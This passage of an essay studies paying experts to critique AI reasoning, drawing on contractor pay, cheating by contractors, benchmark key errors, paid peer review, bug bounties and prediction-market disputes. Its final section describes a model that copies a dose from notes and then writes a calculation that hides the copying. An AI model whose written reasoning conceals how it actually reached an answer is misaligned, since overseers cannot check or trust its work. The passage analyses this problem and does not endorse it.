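AI developers already spend far more on expert feedback than such a test would cost. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals for them, says it pays out more than $4 million a day, which is about $50,000 every 18 minutes. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, and its competitors include Surge AI, Turing, Handshake, Micro1 and Scale AI, which owns the Outlier platform. Gold's *This doctor is training AI to do her job* reports that an analyst at the data firm PitchBook estimated the market was worth at least $17 billion in early 2026.

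In February 2026 Mercor was paying contractors a little over $1 million a day. By May, according to two of its engineers, it was paying more than $2 million a day, shared among more than 30,000 contractors active each week (Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026), *When you go from $2 million a month*). That is about $470 per person per week, or roughly five hours' work at the company's average rate, so for most people this is a side job or an intermittent one. Mercor also advertises a network of more than five million experts, most of whom must have no current work there.

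Pay depends heavily on the profession. The highest rate below comes from a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Most of the others come from Mercor's advertisements, some of them collected by Dagens PS, a Swedish business site.

| Work | Hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | Up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Dermatologist | Up to $250 | Mint |
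| Emergency physician | $100–200 | Mercor |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Lawyer, general | $60–150 | Dagens PS |
| Poet | Up to $150 | Mint |
| Average AI trainer, all levels | $31 | Dagens PS |

The $111 an hour in the earlier examples was Mercor's published average in September 2026. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, has put the figure at about $125, and the company's site now lists $90. At $90, a pharmacist's 40-minute reading costs $60 instead of $74. Workers can also earn less than the advertised rate. Dagens PS cites a report by the Finnish broadcaster Yle about a company that promised Swedish-speaking data labellers at least €26 an hour, while some workers said they earned as little as €3.

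### From interview to training signal

Applicants to Mercor begin with a video interview conducted by an AI system, and a small percentage must also share their screens to show their work, according to Mint. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes how such interviewers assess an applicant's pace, enunciation and use of filler words as well as the technical depth of an answer. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, but one of its listings, *Expert Model Trainer*, which pays $50 to $140 an hour, is open to any academic or working professional with strong research skills. A low acceptance rate is weak evidence that those accepted are good at finding errors, since an interview tests how well they talk about their subject.

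Much of the work is writing and applying rubrics, checklists of what a good answer must contain. Gold describes how Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, does this for Mercor. She asks a model questions based on cases from her own practice, sometimes as a worried parent might ask them and sometimes in the jargon of an intake form. She and other physicians agree on a rubric and grade the model's answers with it. The developer then uses the grades as rewards in training.

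A rubric for the enoxaparin question might look like this:

| Criterion | Points available | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bases the dose on creatinine clearance | 2 | 2 |
| Applies the factor for women | 3 | 0 |
| Recommends 60 mg once a day | 4 | 0 |
| Says to check for bleeding first | 1 | 0 |

The model scores two out of ten. A critique covers only this answer, but a rubric can be used to grade every later answer to the same question. A rubric that takes a pharmacist three hours to write costs $270. If an AI model then applies it to 1,000 answers, the pharmacist's work costs 27 cents per answer, compared with $60 for a separate critique of each.

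However, the pharmacist has to anticipate the model's mistakes, and the model loses no points for an error that nobody expected. Rubrics also suit some subjects better than others. Foody told Gold that Mercor had hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a student humour magazine, to write rubrics for jokes, and found that people disagree about what is funny. Physicians who disagree about treating a frail patient would also struggle to agree on a checklist.

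### How far this is from a critique market

Mercor pays its experts by the hour, according to *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). The penalty for poor work is losing future work. That matters to people who depend on the income, but it is a much less precise incentive than a payment tied to a particular critique.

The bonuses that Brazeal and Shimozawa describe reward finishing a task. A project leader recorded each completed task in a spreadsheet and issued the bonus by hand, sometimes forgetting it or mistyping the amount. Mercor wants to automate 90% of its task-based payments, using a standard signal that a task is complete. That would make payments more reliable, but the signal wouldn't show whether the critique was correct.

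Some projects combine hourly pay with a time limit. bianet interviewed a communications specialist, identified by the pseudonym Victoria, whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. If a buyer paid $90 an hour and set a 30-minute limit for the enoxaparin chain, a critic who skimmed it in 25 minutes would earn $37.50, while one who read it properly in 40 minutes would earn nothing. Such a limit brings back the temptation to rush and makes it stronger.

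American crowdsourcing platforms generally pay when workers submit a task, whereas Chinese ones often pay only after someone confirms that the work meets a standard, according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre. The Chinese practice ties pay more closely to quality, but workers can spend hours on tasks that earn nothing, and the party that owes the money helps decide whether the work is good enough.

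Confidentiality makes independent checks harder. The contractors in these reports mostly spoke anonymously because their contracts forbid them to discuss the work, and they may not know which developer is the client. An outside expert therefore can't see a critique and dispute it, as a trader in an evidence market could. Critics also can't easily show a new buyer how accurate they have been, so a good track record is worth little outside the company that holds it.

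Contractors also say they get little feedback. Victoria said that team leaders rarely answered questions about faulty tasks or changing guidelines, and that some asked contractors not to message them at all. Without the kind of feedback that helped workers in the face-labelling study, a physician can't learn from her mistakes.

### Contractors who paste in AI answers

The most widely reported quality problem is that people hired to critique AI use AI to do it. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than 10,000 people. One said that reviewers had caught "tons" of contractors doing this and that nothing else gets people dismissed as quickly. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes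 anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

Several AI trainers told *New Scientist* why they used chatbots to do their work, according to a summary in HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. "Carol" began by asking a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines, because she was terrified of losing her income, and then found it easier to run everything through one. "Alice" said that only careless people get caught, since anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid the usual signs of machine writing. She felt no guilt and said that companies wanting good data should offer good contracts. These few accounts cannot show how common the practice is.

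A pharmacist who charges $60 to paste in a chatbot's verdict adds nothing, because the buyer can run the chatbot for very little money. The verdict may be correct, since the best models matched or beat individual experts on much of the material in *FindTheFlaws*, but the buyer will mistake it for independent confirmation. Paying critics by comparing their reports could make this worse, since it can reward those who copy the same chatbot.

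Some researchers also worry about "model collapse", in which models get worse after training on text that other models wrote. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told *New Scientist* that the worst case is probably not happening, because even 10% human data is enough to prevent it. For critiques, a more likely harm is that a model trained on another model's feedback will miss the same errors. If neither model detects the missing factor for women, training will reward the wrong dose.

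Companies rely heavily on surveillance to prevent copying. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software to check that they work the hours they bill and don't use AI. "Bob", another *New Scientist* interviewee, had used AI himself before his employer promoted him to catch others. His team examined screenshots taken at random and sometimes found ChatGPT open in another tab. Such software would miss a chatbot on the contractor's phone, and it also collects sensitive material. In April 2026 contractors sued Mercor after a security breach that, according to bianet, exposed recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots.

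Reviewers look for other clues, such as repetitive wording, certain punctuation and unusually fast work. An internal document that Cox obtained forbids them to use AI detectors, because these are unreliable. It also forbids them to tell contractors why they are under suspicion, because that would help contractors hide their use of AI. Both rules make sense for the buyer, but together they leave an honest contractor with no evidence to rebut.

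Even fairly accurate reviewers would remove many honest people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 contractors use AI, and reviewers catch 80 of them but also wrongly accuse 5% of the other 900. They would remove 125 people, of whom 45, or 36%, had not used AI. Seeded errors would give the buyer better evidence of a contractor's accuracy, though a contractor with a good chatbot might find those too.

### Who is doing the work

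A buyer who pays for credentials also needs to know that the credentialed person is doing the work. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, recounts an *Inc.* investigation into Bulba Experts, a Google project that Scale AI was supposed to staff with specialists. According to internal documents from March 2023 to April 2024, contributors flooded the project with gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes", and many still got paid. A former manager said nobody verified the degrees clients required, and that Scale had once assigned 800 spammers to a single team. Scale called the story inaccurate and said the documents showed it had safeguards to remove spam before work reached customers.

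Other people get in by renting or buying an account that has already passed an identity check. Reporters for *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch, joined online groups that trade such accounts. The trade exists because platforms pay more in rich countries. Someone in Kenya can work through a Spanish or Canadian account, hide their location by routing their connection through a home in the account's country, and split the pay with the account's owner. When the reporters posed as an owner offering 40% of the earnings, one man replied that a Canadian already gave him 50%.

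Some of the accounts were for specialist work. One man offered the reporters a team in Kenya that could handle mathematics, physics and chemistry accounts, and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts for fraud. Nobody checked his claims. Some sellers steal from their customers, and the reporters paid $100 for an account that never arrived. Outlier told them that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts. Briefly's *AI training is booming* summarizes a separate investigation in which *Business Insider* found at least 100 Facebook groups selling accounts.

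The people behind these accounts may do good work. One told AlgorithmWatch that platforms mostly suspend accounts for poor quality. But a check at sign-up tests only the account's owner, so a buyer who relies on a medical licence learns nothing about the ability of whoever is logged in. Planting known errors throughout the paid work would test that person directly.

### Unpaid tests and closed accounts

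Experts have reason to distrust buyers too. Dagens PS reports that Reddit users repeatedly complain of unpaid tests and interviews that lead to no work. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* found that Outlier's job advertisements mentioned lower rates during initial training, which in one case could be zero. According to bianet, Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims including that it left waiting time unpaid and misclassified workers as independent contractors.

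*Fast Company* reported a complaint from a worker who said that a company had closed their account for cheating and kept $3,000 they had earned. The worker denied cheating. Withheld pay works like a stake in an evidence market, except that the contractor doesn't choose to put it up, and the company that decides whether they cheated also keeps the money. Careful experts with other income may decide not to take that risk, which would leave the buyer with people who have fewer alternatives.

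### Benchmarks that paid by result

Two well-known collections of test questions for AI came closer to paying for quality. *FindTheFlaws* took its 198 science questions from one of them, GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues built in 2023. Rein's team paid question writers one bonus when other experts in the field answered correctly and another when skilled people from different fields answered wrongly. The outsiders had a reason to try, because they earned a bonus for correct answers, and they could search the web.

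A writer could easily earn the bonus for stumping outsiders with a vague question or a wrong answer key, but would then lose the bonus for experts who answered correctly. Experts matched the key 65% of the time, or 74% after Rein and colleagues set aside clear mistakes that the experts later acknowledged. Outsiders matched it 34% of the time, after spending more than half an hour per question on average. So on about a quarter of the experts' attempts, either the key was wrong or the expert was wrong without recognizing it.

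Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI organized in late 2024, offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Several leading AI models had to fail a question before a person reviewed it. People made about 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions for human review. The final exam has 2,500 questions.

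This kind of filter favours questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly appears to fail. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys and the models never give the same wrong answer as the key. The second column below shows how many of the questions the models appear to fail would have wrong keys. The third adds a check like GPQA's, in which two experts must independently give the same answer as the key. The calculation assumes that each expert agrees with a right key 80% of the time and with a wrong one 10% of the time.

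| Share of sound questions the models solve | Wrong keys after the model filter | Wrong keys after two experts also agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 21% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 51% | 1.6% |

This can happen even if writers don't cheat. They make the same number of mistakes in every row, but better models remove more of the sound questions. The experts' check works well as long as their mistakes are unrelated, but it also discards 36% of the sound questions that remain.

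Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam looked at the questions that passed the filter, but they did not have to verify an author's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organization, examined the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions, using an AI system to search the literature and human experts to check a sample. It estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. A later review by the exam's organizers put the figure at about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. Either rate is high enough to distort comparisons between leading models. The similarity to the middle row of the table proves little, because the 5% is an assumption. The table does show that a filter can turn a small rate of honest mistakes into a large one.

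Companies that pay experts to defeat models face the same problem. Mercor's experts write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems difficult enough to make a model fail, and then correct its answer, according to Dagens PS. Making models fail is becoming harder. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for Surge AI, said he wrote problems that he was sure no model would solve for two years, and ChatGPT solved them in half an hour. As models fail less often, a larger share of their apparent failures will be the expert's mistakes, and a developer who trains on those corrections will teach the model wrong answers. Before paying a bonus for defeating a model, a buyer should have another expert answer the question without seeing the first expert's answer.

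### Training a possible replacement

Experts who find errors also help developers build systems that could do the experts' jobs. Foody openly told Fortune (2025) that he expects AI to automate perhaps two thirds of knowledge work, which he thinks would free people to cure diseases and explore space. He has also predicted that within ten years most jobs will largely consist of training AI agents. His company sells training, so it has a commercial interest in both predictions.

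Several of these workers think the threat is limited. Chiao hopes AI will take over the forms and notes that keep doctors from their patients, but says it can't replace what a doctor notices when sitting with someone. Sara Kubik, a lawyer who works for Mercor in slow months, told Mint that she had learned AI's limitations from the job. She doubts it will replace lawyers, though she is less sure about legal assistants. Mercor's own tests partly support her view for now. On 1,749 legal tasks that it grades as finished work, such as memos and marked-up contracts, the best model scores 27.4%. In accounting, the best score is 71.5%.

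Others are uneasy but need the money. Katie Williams, a video editor who captions and rates clips, jokes with friends that she is training AI to take her job. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a car journalist who lost his job after more than 20 years, spends 20 to 30 hours a week critiquing AI-written news articles. He worries about job losses but reasons that AI would continue without him. A freelance journalist in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* said that reviewing AI videos for Meta gave him enough stability to keep reporting. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, objects that training AI teaches people to accept work that is good enough instead of aiming for the best.

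Buyers need to know whether this conflict makes critics hold back. At least one contractor told Cox of choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst ones to sabotage the models, but doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other raters. Known-answer questions would catch someone who did this often, but not a pharmacist who reports every obvious slip and keeps quiet about the subtle errors that only a specialist would notice.

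An expert's incentive to hold back depends on how many people share the knowledge. Suppose a year of everyone's work brings automation forward enough to cost each expert $100,000 in lost income. If 30,000 experts contribute equally, each one's careful work costs them about $3, too little to matter. If only 30 people know the subject, the cost is about $3,300. Hourly pay doesn't offset this loss, and it gives contractors another reason to prolong a project. A reward for confirmed errors would help. An expert in the small group who could report 500 subtle errors a year would break even at about $7 per error, provided the buyer can find someone else qualified to confirm them.

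## Field evidence: paid peer review and bounties for errors

Contractors' confidentiality agreements make it hard for outsiders to learn which payment rules get AI developers better critiques. More is public about other fields where people earn money by criticizing complex work. Journal referees are the closest human parallel. A referee looks for mistakes in a long expert argument and explains them to an editor, who acts as the judge. But editors also ask referees whether a paper is important, and they rarely find out later which errors a referee missed.

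### Paying journal referees

Most referees work for free. In *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion*, Cotton, Alam and colleagues tested paying referees $250 at the journal *Critical Care Medicine*. From September 2023 to March 2024, the journal alternated every two weeks between its standard invitation and one that offered the money. Referees who accepted a paid invitation and submitted a review received the $250 regardless of the review's quality.

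| Outcome | No payment | $250 offered |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations sent | 301 | 414 |
| Invitations accepted | 48% | 53% |
| Invitations that led to a review | 42% | 50% |
| Median time to a review | 12 days | 11 days |
| Median quality score from editors, out of 100 | 75 | 75 |

*Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, a conference abstract on the same trial, reports that chance could explain the difference in acceptance. The difference in completed reviews is more convincing, though only just statistically significant. Among referees who accepted, 94% of those offered payment finished their reviews, compared with 88% of the others.

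The extra reviews were expensive because the journal also paid people who would have reviewed for free. At the unpaid rate, the 414 paid invitations would have produced about 175 reviews instead of 206. The journal spent $51,500 to gain 31 extra reviews, or about $1,650 each. Cotton and colleagues estimate that paying every referee would cost the journal nearly $150,000 a year.

The money had no visible effect on quality. Editors scored 205 of the 333 reviews and rated the paid and unpaid ones alike, as the theory predicts for a flat fee per critique. Payment also sped up reviews in an earlier experiment at an economics journal, which Cotton and colleagues cite, where a $100 gift card shortened the median review time by eight days.

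### Paying only for good reviews

*Biology Open*, a journal of The Company of Biologists, pays reviewers, but not for late or poor reviews. The scheme began with a pilot of 20 manuscripts in the second half of 2024, for which the journal recruited 80 reviewers in advance. Freelancers earned £220 per manuscript, while reviewers on a retainer earned £600 a quarter and had to review up to three manuscripts if asked (EASE, *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?*, 2025). The freelancers did better, according to the journal's own report on the pilot, *Fast & Fair peer review*.

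The journal made the freelance plan its normal procedure in spring 2025. Wilson (2026), in *ECR Asks*, interviewed its editor-in-chief, Daniel Gorelick, about how it works. Reviewers have four days. Editors grade every review, and a reviewer whose work is merely adequate gets an email explaining what to improve next time. A reviewer who gets a poor grade receives no money and no further work. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* gives the results for manuscripts submitted in 2025:

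| Outcome | Conventional review | Paid review |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations accepted | 23% | 67% |
| Reviewers who finished after accepting | 87% | 98% |
| Average working days to a first decision | 37.7 | 5.5 |
| Papers finally accepted | 61% | 59% |

About 66% of paid invitations therefore led to a review, compared with 20% of conventional ones. Money probably explains part of the difference, but *Critical Care Medicine* offered a similar sum and gained only eight percentage points. For paid reviews, *Biology Open* invites people who have already signed a contract and know the deadline. It also didn't assign papers to the two systems at random. Gorelick (2026) explains in *Biology Open 2025* that the conventional route handled papers for which no contracted reviewer had the right expertise, along with some papers transferred from sister journals.

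The evidence on quality is encouraging but limited. Editors gave fewer low scores to paid reviews than to conventional ones. Gorelick told Wilson that he thinks quality has risen, but that he had not yet done the statistics. Part of any improvement may come from selection, because the journal hires only scientists at least five years past their doctorate and drops those who do badly. The same payment might therefore not make a buyer's existing critics more careful.

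Gorelick also takes the journal's steady acceptance rate, 33% to 35% over three years, as a sign that standards did not slip. This is weak evidence, because a journal can accept the same share of papers while its referees catch more errors or fewer. Neither journal measured how many errors its referees found. Gorelick would like to have applicants review an unpublished manuscript and compare their reports with a model review, which would come closer to measuring how well they find errors.

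### Rewards for errors in published papers

The ERROR programme (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research) pays reviewers to look for mistakes in the data, code and statistics behind published papers. The Publication Plan's *Uncovering scientific ERRORs* (2024) reports that reviewers earn a bonus that depends on the extent of the errors they find. Their task is close to critiquing AI reasoning, because they have to trace a conclusion back through the steps that produced it.

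Malte Elson, a psychologist at the University of Bern, helped start the programme and took the idea from the software industry. In Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, he gives the example of a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which encouraged European governments to cut spending. Three years passed before Thomas Herndon, then a graduate student, showed that it contained errors.

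ERROR checks a paper only if its authors agree, and it pays them too, with a bonus that also depends on what the reviewer finds. Their cooperation gives reviewers access to data and code that a journal referee may never see. But authors with private doubts about a paper can decline, so the share of ERROR's papers with mistakes is weak evidence about science in general. Jan Wessel, a neuroscientist who took part, told The Transmitter (*Bounty hunting for blunders*) that he had known Elson since college and that they discussed which of his papers to submit.

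People can also disagree about how serious an error is, as Wessel's case shows. He reported the errors that the review found in his paper to the journal, whose editor decided they did not warrant a correction. A programme that pays more for serious errors has to settle such disagreements, because critics gain by making an error sound worse. If a buyer paid $50 for a minor error and $500 for a major one, a pharmacist who found the missing factor for women would earn $450 more if the error were classed as major. In the enoxaparin example, the buyer could define a major error as one that changes the recommended dose, then recalculate the dose to check.

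### Structured evaluations as a test for AI reviewers

The Unjournal commissions public evaluations of economics and policy research that closely resemble structured critiques. Its evaluators write a report, rate the paper on several scales and state how uncertain they are about each rating. They earn $350 to $450 each, according to The Unjournal's *Grant Proposal*, which also estimates that a review in these fields takes roughly a full day. Over an eight-hour day, that is about $44 to $56 an hour, well below the $90 average that Mercor lists, so some evaluators presumably have motives besides money.

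A package of two evaluations costs The Unjournal around $1,700. About half of that pays the evaluators, and the rest covers managing the process, incentives for authors and overheads. The Unjournal thinks AI reviewers might reduce the total to about $400. The computing would cost a few dollars, so nearly all of the $400 would still pay people to choose the papers and oversee the results.

The Unjournal has begun to test whether AI could replace human evaluators. In a pilot, GPT-5.2 Pro evaluated 55 papers that at least two people had already evaluated. Its ratings correlated moderately with theirs, at about 0.4 to 0.6 depending on the scale. To compare the written criticisms, the researchers identified the most important points the human evaluators had made. A GPT-5 model then judged what share of these points the AI review had covered. Its estimates ranged from 40% for a study of child development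 to 100% for a paper on the benefits of science.

The researchers inspected the matches themselves and found that some were wrong. In one paper, a human evaluator had found a unit conversion error, while the AI review criticized the wording of a question on the same subject. The model scored this as 90% agreement. In another, it reported a 75% match for a serious statistical flaw that the AI review does not seem to have identified. A buyer who paid critics based on this kind of comparison would reward them for mentioning the right topic, even if they missed the error.

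The AI reviews also raised many points that no human evaluator had made. Some may be errors that the experts missed and others may be false alarms, so someone qualified has to check each one. At the time of the proposal, nobody had done this for any of the papers, and The Unjournal wants to pay people to do it. It accepts that even its experts' evaluations are not ground truth, and plans to rely mainly on criticisms that several evaluators raised, especially those that the paper's authors accepted.

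Another comparison of AI with paid human reviewers gave a much clearer result. Gary King and Steven Worthington run rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays academics to review drafts before submission. They took 134 of its human reviews and had Claude Opus review the same papers. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports that GPT-5.5, as judge, chose the AI review every time. Three former journal editors compared ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time, or in 26 of 30 judgments if each editor ranked all ten.

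King had expected to find a justification for human reviewing, and says the service will have to change. But the editors judged which review was better and did not establish whether each criticism was correct. An AI review that lists ten plausible problems may look more thorough than a human review that identifies the single fatal mistake. King and Worthington also worry that AI reviewers will push research towards conventional ideas. They suggest that some journals could stop routinely using human referees and let the editor judge each paper after reading it, an AI review and the author's reply.

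### Bug bounties and the cost of sorting reports

Software companies have long paid strangers to find security flaws in their products. The best reports include a working attack that the company can run to check the claim, so they resemble a critique of step six in the enoxaparin chain much more than a dispute about whether a frail patient should have the drug. Bounties also attract many participants, roughly one for every $50 of prize money by one estimate.

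Language models have made plausible reports very easy to write, but someone still has to read each one. The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, ended their cash bounty in January 2026 for this reason. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said that more than 15% of reports had once described real vulnerabilities, but that the share fell below 5% in 2025. He had earlier said that each report occupied three or four people for at least half an hour, and sometimes for several hours.

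With three people spending half an hour on each report, a project spends ten hours sorting reports for every real vulnerability if 15% of reports are valid, and 30 hours if 5% are. At $90 an hour, that is $900 and $2,700 per vulnerability. Curl's bounties had averaged a little over $1,000, so at 5% a buyer who paid its reviewers would spend more on rejecting bad reports than on rewarding good ones. The earlier calculation of what a bounty must pay for a critic to break even leaves out the cost of sorting.

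Like the penalty for rejected claims described earlier, a deposit that senders lose when the judge rejects their report would discourage the worst reports. With a $1,000 bounty and a 5% chance of acceptance, a $53 deposit would be enough to make chatbot-written reports unprofitable. The deposit would also deter newcomers who have a real finding but doubt that the judge will recognize it. A buyer could return deposits for honest mistakes, but the judge would have to spend more time deciding which mistakes were honest.

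AI can improve the quality of reports as well as increase their number. In autumn 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl's maintainers a long list of suspected bugs that he had found with AI code analysers, which led to dozens of fixes. Rogers used tools built for the task and knew enough to select among their findings. A buyer of critiques has little reason to ban AI assistance outright, but it needs to make senders check their reports, for example by refusing to read any report that doesn't include a demonstration of the error, such as a failing calculation.

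### Bounties for AI safety problems

A research report written in the first half of 2023 concludes that bug bounties for dangerous behaviour in AI systems are worth trying. It estimates that each trial would cost $50,000 to $500,000 and take a project manager one to six months. It recommends three designs, listed here with the most promising first.

| Design | Who decides what earns a prize | Who can take part | Largest prize |
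|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | An independent body or government that sets thresholds in advance | Anyone | $1 million |
| Open contest run by an AI company | A panel of experts | Anyone | $10,000 |
| Private testing | The company, working with security vetters | Invited testers with extra access | $100,000 |

The report expresses less confidence that bounties would help AI as much as they have helped software. A programmer can often fix a reported bug quickly, but an AI company may have no quick way to remove a bad behaviour from a model. The nearest existing programme for AI systems had produced fewer useful examples than other ways of testing them, although someone familiar with the subject thought later programmes could do much better. The report also warns that participants might produce something harmful or leak details of a model, and that a bounty could keep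 good examples of danger from the public if the company insists on secrecy. For these reasons it recommends an annual safety review and leaves open whether bounties will remain beneficial as AI becomes more capable.

Most of the risks are smaller for errors in reasoning, since a wrong enoxaparin dose doesn't give anyone a dangerous new ability. But the errors people find are just as hard to fix. Correcting one chain of reasoning helps one patient, and the model may make the same mistake again. A bounty is therefore worth more to a buyer who collects enough examples of an error to test for it or train against it.

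Sorting reports could take up much of the budget for a public contest. If each $50 in prize money attracted one participant, a $50,000 fund would attract about 1,000 people. If each sent in one report and an expert at $90 an hour took 30 minutes to assess it, the sorting would cost $45,000. An invitation-only programme would avoid most of this expense, but would have to choose participants by their credentials or past results.

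### When the judges have bets on the answer

Prediction markets are a large real-world test of disputes in which people stake money on a ruling. On the international version of Polymarket, one of the largest such markets, anyone who posts a bond can propose how a bet should be settled. The proposal stands unless someone challenges it within a set period, usually between two hours and two days. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that about 1.5% of proposals are disputed. After a second dispute, holders of the cryptocurrency UMA vote on the outcome in proportion to their holdings, and those on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to the winners.

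This is fairly similar to a critique market that lets people pay to challenge a judge's decision. Many of the disputes are about what words mean, as arguments about professional standards often are. One market with more than $200 million in trading depended on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit. But the voters don't have to know anything about the subject, and most are anonymous.

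Voters who settle Polymarket disputes can rule on their own bets. The Wall Street Journal analysed a year of public trading and voting records, and Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* reprints its findings. At least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. In *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, a Barron's article, Devor (2026) examined a random sample of 50 votes from a four-month period and found such voters in 36 of them (72%). Sampling error alone can't explain the difference between the two rates. The analyses covered different periods and may have linked voters to bets in different ways, so the true rate remains uncertain.

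In all 36 cases that Devor found, the voters with bets voted for the outcome that would pay them. Honest voters might do the same, since someone who believes the answer is "no" has reason both to bet on it and to vote for it. Hart Lambur, UMA's founder, replied that these votes had not changed any of the results. A better test of whether bets bias votes would compare voters who had bets with voters who did not, on disputes where an independent panel had established the answer.

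The penalty for losing a vote is a poor safeguard when a voter has a large bet on the result. A voter who would lose $100 for being in the minority, but would win $5,000 if the market settled their way, gains from a dishonest vote that raises the chance of that result by more than two percentage points. The penalty also depends on the majority's opinion rather than the truth. *SoK* (2025), a survey of these markets, notes that voters may be afraid to vote for the right answer if large holders have visibly backed the wrong one. In a dispute over whether Donald Trump had spoken to Xi Jinping in March 2026, the odds of "yes" reached 96.5% after a voter with about 10% of the vote announced support for it. When Polymarket published a clarification that favoured "no", dozens of voters switched.

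Voting power is so concentrated that a few people can decide many cases. The survey found that five wallets, the accounts that hold the tokens, controlled 45.6% of the votes. A widely repeated claim is that nine wallets dominate the disputes. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* credits it to the Wall Street Journal, but it comes from Bloomberg's *Nine crypto whales dominate Polymarket disputes worth billions*. Bloomberg also counted 230 contracts that went through the dispute process in April 2026, with more than $1 billion in combined trading.

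UMA is secure only if control of the vote costs more than anyone could win by abusing it. In May 2026 all the tokens together were worth about $46 million, so a majority would have cost around $23 million at that price, though a large purchase would push the price up. An attacker may need much less than a majority. According to Gensyn, one holder with just over a quarter of the votes got a market to settle as though Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, when there was no evidence that it had. About $7 million in bets depended on the answer.

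"Scout", a voter who bets on disputes, defended the practice to the Journal, saying that voters without bets spend five minutes at most on their research. He sees a choice between traders with a conflict of interest and ignorant people without one. A voting group had dismissed him over allegations of market manipulation, which he denies. A hospital that buys critiques could instead hire pharmacists who have no bets and check their work against known answers.

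### Language models as arbiters

In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026), Wen, Zhou and Huang tested five AI models, which have no bets of their own, on 259 disputed Polymarket questions that had since been settled. They told the models to search the web only for information from before the vote, asked each question three times and took the majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA's ruling 89.6% of the time, Qwen Max 89.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 88.0%. Two versions of GPT-4o agreed less often, at 78.4% and 71.4%.

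These figures measure agreement with the token holders, not accuracy. If the voters got a case wrong, a model that got it right lost a point. The models might also have seen later reports of the result, since the only safeguard was an instruction not to use them. If most disputes ended in "no", a program that always answered "no" would also have scored well. Still, the study suggests that a model could give a cheap first ruling that voters would usually accept.

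The researchers also tested whether models could tell from a question's rules that people would later dispute it. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen, Zhou and Huang conclude that most disputes arise from conflicting or incomplete reports about events, not from badly written rules. A buyer of critiques should therefore budget for disputes even after writing careful instructions.

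Gensyn, which runs its own AI-settled markets, proposes giving the first ruling to a fixed AI model and letting token holders overturn it only with a large majority. The required majority depends on how often the model is wrong. If it is wrong 5% of the time, Gensyn's formula sets the threshold at 95%, so an attacker would need 95% of the vote, instead of half, to reverse a correct ruling.

The same rule makes the model's mistakes very hard to correct. Anyone with slightly more than 5% of the vote could block a correction, and the largest of the five wallets in the survey must hold at least 9%. If every disagreement in the study by Wen, Zhou and Huang were the model's mistake, DeepSeek's error rate would be about 10%, and the two largest wallets could together protect any wrong ruling that paid them. Gensyn accepts this risk because it expects such rulings to be rare. But people choose which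 bets to make, and Gensyn acknowledges that an AI model's errors tend to follow patterns that an attacker can learn. A company selling a medical model could learn them too, so a hospital that used an AI judge would need a panel of pharmacists that could overrule it by an ordinary majority.

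## Model studies: what happens when critiques of reasoning become training signals

Training a model on critics' verdicts makes its reasoning more like the reasoning that critics accepted. Whether the reasoning improves depends on what critics can judge by reading it.

### Three things a critique can assess

A critique can assess whether the answer is right, whether the written argument is valid, and whether that argument shows how the model reached the answer. Suppose the model corrects step six of the enoxaparin chain, gets a creatinine clearance of 27 mL/min and recommends 60 mg once a day. A pharmacist can check the dose against the label and confirm that each step follows from the one before.

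But suppose the patient's notes also contained another doctor's order for 60 mg once a day. The model may have copied the order and then written a calculation that leads to it. The chain would read the same either way, so the pharmacist can't tell whether the model copied the dose or calculated it. This makes no difference to this patient, but if the next patient's notes contain a wrong order, the model may copy that too and support it with a calculation that hides a mistake.

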